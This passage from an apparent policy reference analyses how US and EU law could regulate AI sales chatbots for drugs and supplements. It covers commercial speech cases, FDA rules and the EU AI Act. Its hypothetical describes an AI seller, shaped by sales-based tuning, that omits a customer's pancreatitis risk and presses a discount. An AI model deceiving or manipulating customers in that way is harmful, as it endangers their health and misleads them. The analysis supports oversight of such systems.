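The rule would do little to restrain AI sellers and might even help them. It might bind a manufacturer's telephone agent, but a text chat is not obviously a broadcast. News/Media Alliance's *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* notes that digital advertisers use the exemption too, but nobody yet knows whether the rule will cover them. A chat has no airtime to pay for, so a company could attach the entire summary and keep selling. If television advertising became unaffordable,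 drug companies would move money online, some of it into conversations that the FDA cannot see.

### How courts judge limits on advertising

Virginia once treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise the price of a prescription drug. The state feared that price competition would lower professional standards. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law and explicitly gave commercial speech First Amendment protection for the first time.

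Four years later the court considered a New York order that barred electricity companies from promoting electricity use, which the state had issued during a fuel shortage. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the test that judges still apply:

- The advertisement must concern lawful activity and must not mislead. If it fails on either count, the government may ban it.
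- The government must have a substantial interest at stake.
- The restriction must directly advance that interest.
- The restriction must go no further than the interest requires.

New York lost on the last condition. Saving energy was plainly a substantial interest, and less advertising would probably mean less consumption. But the order also banned advertising for efficient devices that would have saved electricity. In a footnote, the majority added that in recent years the court had not approved any blanket ban on commercial speech unless the speech was deceptive or related to unlawful activity.

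A later case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), may have made the *Central Hudson* test harder to pass. Vermont had barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of individual doctors' prescribing to plan sales visits, while leaving the records open to other users. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three, though an appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Justice Kennedy wrote that speech "in aid of pharmaceutical marketing" is protected expression and that limits aimed at disfavoured speakers or purposes face heightened scrutiny. *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, points out that the majority never made clear what this meant for the *Central Hudson* test.

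Judges are more lenient toward rules that require an advertiser to add information. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures, as long as they are not unduly burdensome. The FDA would want judges to apply that standard to its broadcast rule. In 2018, however, the court ruled against a California notice for pregnancy centres, partly because a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages would have drowned out the centres' own message. Adding ten minutes of side effects to a 60-second commercial would obscure the advertiser's message even more.

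### Banning prescription drug advertising to the public

Public Citizen asks the FDA to ban consumer advertising under section 502(n), which is a weak legal basis. Under that section, a drug is misbranded unless its advertisements include certain information, and Congress even wrote the sentence about reporting side effects that published consumer advertisements must carry. Because the section sets out what consumer advertising must contain, it is hard to read as a power to forbid that advertising. A ban passed by Congress, as Senators Sanders and King propose, would avoid that problem and leave only the constitutional one.

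Public Citizen's main answer to the First Amendment objection is that drug advertising is inherently misleading and so has no protection. But its petition also contains evidence against that position. Public Citizen concedes that the advertisements largely follow FDA guidelines, and it cites a 2018 sample of 97 in which a quarter gave figures for how well the drug worked. In another study it cites, people who saw an advertisement with a table of trial results rated the drug as less effective than people who saw the same advertisement without the table. Public Citizen uses that result to show that missing numbers mislead people, but a judge could just as easily conclude that requiring the numbers would correct the impression without a ban.

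If the advertisements are protected, the government could easily show a substantial interest in patients' health. It is less clear whether a ban would directly advance that interest, because the evidence described earlier suggests that a ban would prevent some unneeded prescriptions but also leave some ill people untreated.

The last condition would probably defeat the ban. Public Citizen argues that narrower measures have failed for decades, and letters sent after an ad has run haven't worked well. But the government hasn't tried several other narrower measures. The FDA has never implemented its power to review television commercials before they air, and its rules don't require advertisers to quantify a drug's benefits. Congress could also end the tax deduction for drug advertising, which the petition describes as a public subsidy. That change might be challenged in court too, but it would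 not prohibit any advertising.

The most awkward precedent for stricter rules is *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), which concerned compounded drugs. In 1997 Congress had exempted these drugs from FDA approval on condition that pharmacies did not advertise particular ones. The government argued that advertising was a fair sign of large-scale manufacturing, so the ban would separate genuine pharmacists from unlicensed manufacturers. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ban down by five votes to four. The majority listed ways to make the same distinction without restricting speech, such as forbidding pharmacies to use commercial-scale equipment or to sell compounded drugs wholesale.

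The dissenters, led by Justice Breyer, feared that patients who saw the advertisements would talk their doctors into prescribing drugs they didn't need. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that this would not have justified the ban either, partly because it doubted that doctors would prescribe unnecessary medicine on request. A trial that Kravitz and colleagues published three years later supports the dissenters on that point. The majority's other reason was a principle, which no trial can refute, that the government may not keep truthful information from people for fear that they will make bad decisions.

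Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen accepts that the courts might block new controls, but told Axios that if the FDA never tries, "it's lost the battle before it starts."

The FDA has separately asked Congress for power to treat a drug as misbranded when an unbalanced advertisement gives a misleading impression. This request is on firmer legal ground because it targets misleading speech. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, still wants Congress to refuse because the power would restrict truthful advertising about the most rigorously tested products in the world. That objection has some force for approved drugs but very little for compounded ones.

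### Duties for AI sellers

Constitutional law gives governments much more freedom to regulate what a business does than what it says, so a rule's chances in court depend heavily on how Congress or a state words it. A company could argue that everything its chatbot writes is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output is speech. Judges may be more willing to accept that argument when a company is plainly advertising its own product.

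Keeping conversation logs is the easiest duty to defend, because it doesn't restrict what companies say and telephone sellers already keep records for the FTC. Storage would cost almost nothing. If a company holds 150,000 conversations a month, each 2,000 words long (about 12 kilobytes), five years of them would take up 108 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The larger burden is protecting so many private medical conversations. A good rule would set a deletion date, have companies remove names where possible, and require them to hand over transcripts only on a formal demand.

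A rule requiring tests before launch would also regulate conduct rather than speech, provided the company only has to run the tests, correct the problems it finds and keep the results. If an agency had to approve the system first, the rule would look more like a licence to speak, and companies would challenge it as one. The cost depends mostly on who reads the test chats. Suppose a company runs 1,000 simulated conversations after each round of tuning, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each. That is $10,000 a round, or $520,000 a year for weekly tuning. If software picks out the 50 most suspicious chats and the reviewer reads only those, the annual cost falls to $26,000. Either sum would be small for Hims & Hers. A supplement brand with sales of $500,000 would spend about 5% of its revenue on even the cheaper version, and would probably retune less often.

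Regulators can test accuracy by comparing a seller's claims with the evidence it holds, but they have no such obvious standard for persuasion, because persuading customers is legal. A regulator could not sensibly set a maximum conversion rate. It could require a company to ask paid volunteers after a chat how well they think the product works and what its risks are, and to compare their answers with the evidence. This would measure net impression, which the FTC already considers, and it could catch a pitch that misleads people using only true statements.

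A ban on selling inside personal health conversations is the hardest of these duties to defend, since it restricts truthful speech because of its subject. It also resembles the Vermont law, because it would let a company use what a customer discloses for treatment but not for marketing. But the justices said in *Sorrell* that a broad privacy law, which let information out only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, would be a different case, and they gave the federal health privacy rules as an example. A legislature would therefore do better to let companies use what patients disclose only for treatment, unless the patient agrees otherwise, than to ban chatbots from selling. Either version would heavily restrict a telehealth company, since nearly every conversation on its site is about somebody's health, but the company could put the sales pitch on an ordinary page and keep the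 chat for medical questions.

Companies could easily evade a rule against automatic tuning on sales alone. A company could give politeness a little weight and truthfully say that it no longer tunes on sales alone. It could also switch to customer ratings, which could be worse, judging by *Machine Bullshit*. Requiring companies to penalize a system for unsupported health claims during tuning would address the problem more directly. Such a penalty worked fairly well in the courtroom experiments, though it reduced persuasiveness somewhat. Companies would still object that the rule interferes with their use of data for marketing. But it would leave them free to use sales data, and they have no constitutional right to sales from false claims.

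### Europe's ban and its AI law

A 2001 directive requires every EU country to ban advertising prescription medicines to the public. It also bans advertising any medicine that lacks a marketing authorisation, a rule that covers most compounded products. Britain has kept both rules since leaving the EU.

Sellers and regulators argue over what counts as advertising. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that a manufacturer could publish a prescription drug's leaflet on its website if it reproduced the approved text faithfully and only people looking for the information would find it. Under the ruling, a company that selects or rewrites the information for promotional reasons is advertising. An AI seller could therefore probably give the leaflet to a customer who asked for it. But it would break the EU's ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public once it began choosing which parts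 to stress, which is most of what an AI tuned for selling does.

Companies usually get round the ban by advertising something other than the drug. Drug companies pay for disease awareness campaigns, which are legal if they don't refer to a medicine. Online clinics advertise a weight-loss programme or a consultation, then show customers the drug after they fill in a questionnaire. In 2025 the Court of Justice gave some room to this approach when it held that certain discounts on prescriptions promoted the choice of pharmacy, not the medicines.

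British regulators have been stricter about weight-loss drugs. In July 2025 the Advertising Standards Authority published nine rulings against advertisers of weight-loss medicines. It reasoned that all licensed weight-loss injections were prescription-only, so an advertisement for "weight loss injections" promoted a prescription drug even if it named no brand. The authority told the companies not to run the advertisements again, but it cannot impose fines, and a company can reword an advertisement in minutes. By most estimates, more than a million people in Britain were using these drugs by then, most of them paying privately. The ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public has kept branded drug commercials off British television, but it has not stopped a large online trade. Nobody seems to have measured how many people it has spared from unsuitable treatment.

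The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices reaches further, because it covers supplements and tests. It treats false claims that a product can cure illness as always unfair, and it lets courts require traders to prove factual claims. It also bars traders from exploiting a misfortune they know about if it is serious enough to impair a customer's judgment. That describes an AI seller that presses harder after a customer mentions a lump. It is unclear whether a company "knows" what only its software has read, and the answer could decide how useful this provision is. Britain has its own version of these rules, and since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court.

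Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, comes closest to banning manipulative AI sellers outright. An AI system breaks it if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person then takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
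- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate clause in Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The article requires significant harm, which excludes much of the selling described in this reference. A man who buys a useless sleep supplement may lose only €40. If software misleads 10,000 men in the same way, they lose €400,000 between them. The article does mention harm to groups, but a regulator would have to argue that many small losses add up to a significant one. The case is much clearer when a chatbot talks a patient into a drug that is dangerous for her. It is also unclear whether a system that learned its tactics from sales data is "purposefully" manipulative. Under the act's preamble, intent to harm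 is not required, and ordinary advertising practices that comply with other laws are exempt. No authority appears to have used Article 5 against a seller of medical products.

An AI seller could also become a medical device under EU law by giving advice that is too specific. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, examined a chatbot for stroke patients and found that small choices, such as how far it tailors its answers, can turn unregulated general information into regulated medical advice. Software that informs treatment decisions usually falls into a class that the AI Act treats as high-risk, which brings requirements for logging, accuracy and human oversight similar to those American critics want. Those requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. Marsfeldt and colleagues also cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customised health chatbots. None had approval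 as a medical device from European, American or Australian regulators, although 59% took the role of a medical expert, so many developers may be ignoring the distinction between general information and medical advice.

### One chat under every rule

Suppose a telehealth company's AI seller offers compounded semaglutide mixed with vitamin B12. A customer writes that she hates how she looks and that she once had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that the approved drug's label warns about. The AI seller replies that the product has "the same active ingredient as Wegovy", that most people find it gentle, and that the discount ends tonight, but doesn't mention pancreatitis. No person wrote this reply; the system generated it after learning that similar replies lead to sales.

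| Rule | Would it reach this chat? | Would an American court uphold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Yes, for the implied equivalence and probably for the silence about pancreatitis | Probably, though a New York judge was lenient about similar wording |
| End of adequate provision | No; a text chat is probably not a broadcast, and the drug has no approved label to summarize | Doubtful |
| Ban under section 502(n) | Only if the company counts as a manufacturer, packer or distributor | Probably not |
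| New misbranding power | Yes, if Congress covers whoever runs the advertisement | Probably |
| Conversation logs | Yes, but only afterwards, when an investigator reads them | Very probably |
| Accuracy tests before launch | Yes, if some test customers mention past illnesses | Probably, without an approval step |
| No selling in health conversations | Yes; the pitch would have to stop at her second sentence | Uncertain; a general privacy rule is safer |
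| Penalty for unsupported claims in tuning | Partly; it might miss the omission | Probably |
| Limits on compounding | Yes, by removing the product | Yes |

In the EU, the company could not lawfully advertise the product to her. If the drug injured her, the case might also meet the threshold in Article 5.

Limits on compounding have the best prospects in court because they regulate the drug rather than what the seller says about it. Existing rules bar a pharmacy from making "essentially copies" of a commercially available drug regularly or in inordinate amounts, and the shortage that had let compounders copy semaglutide ended in February 2025. The company will say that its product isn't a copy because it contains added B12. The woman's protection may therefore depend on whether the vitamin makes a real difference to her, a medical question that a regulator can investigate without reading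 any chats.

The justices in *Western States* also thought, as Kahan and Shapiro explain, that a warning on each compounded drug would deal with the fear that patients might be misled. The warning would state that the drug had not undergone FDA testing and that its risks were unknown. Congress could require an AI seller to give that warning in the chat, and the rule would very likely survive a lawsuit. It would cost nothing, but the eBook and political experiments suggest that a bare label changes few decisions. The warning would probably do more if the AI seller had to connect it to what the customer had said, for example by telling a customer who mentioned having had pancreatitis that people with that history should speak to a doctor before taking the drug.

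None of the drug rules would stop the company from offering her a supplement or a blood test instead. Of the rules in the table, only the FTC's part of current law and the duties on AI sellers would apply to those offers.
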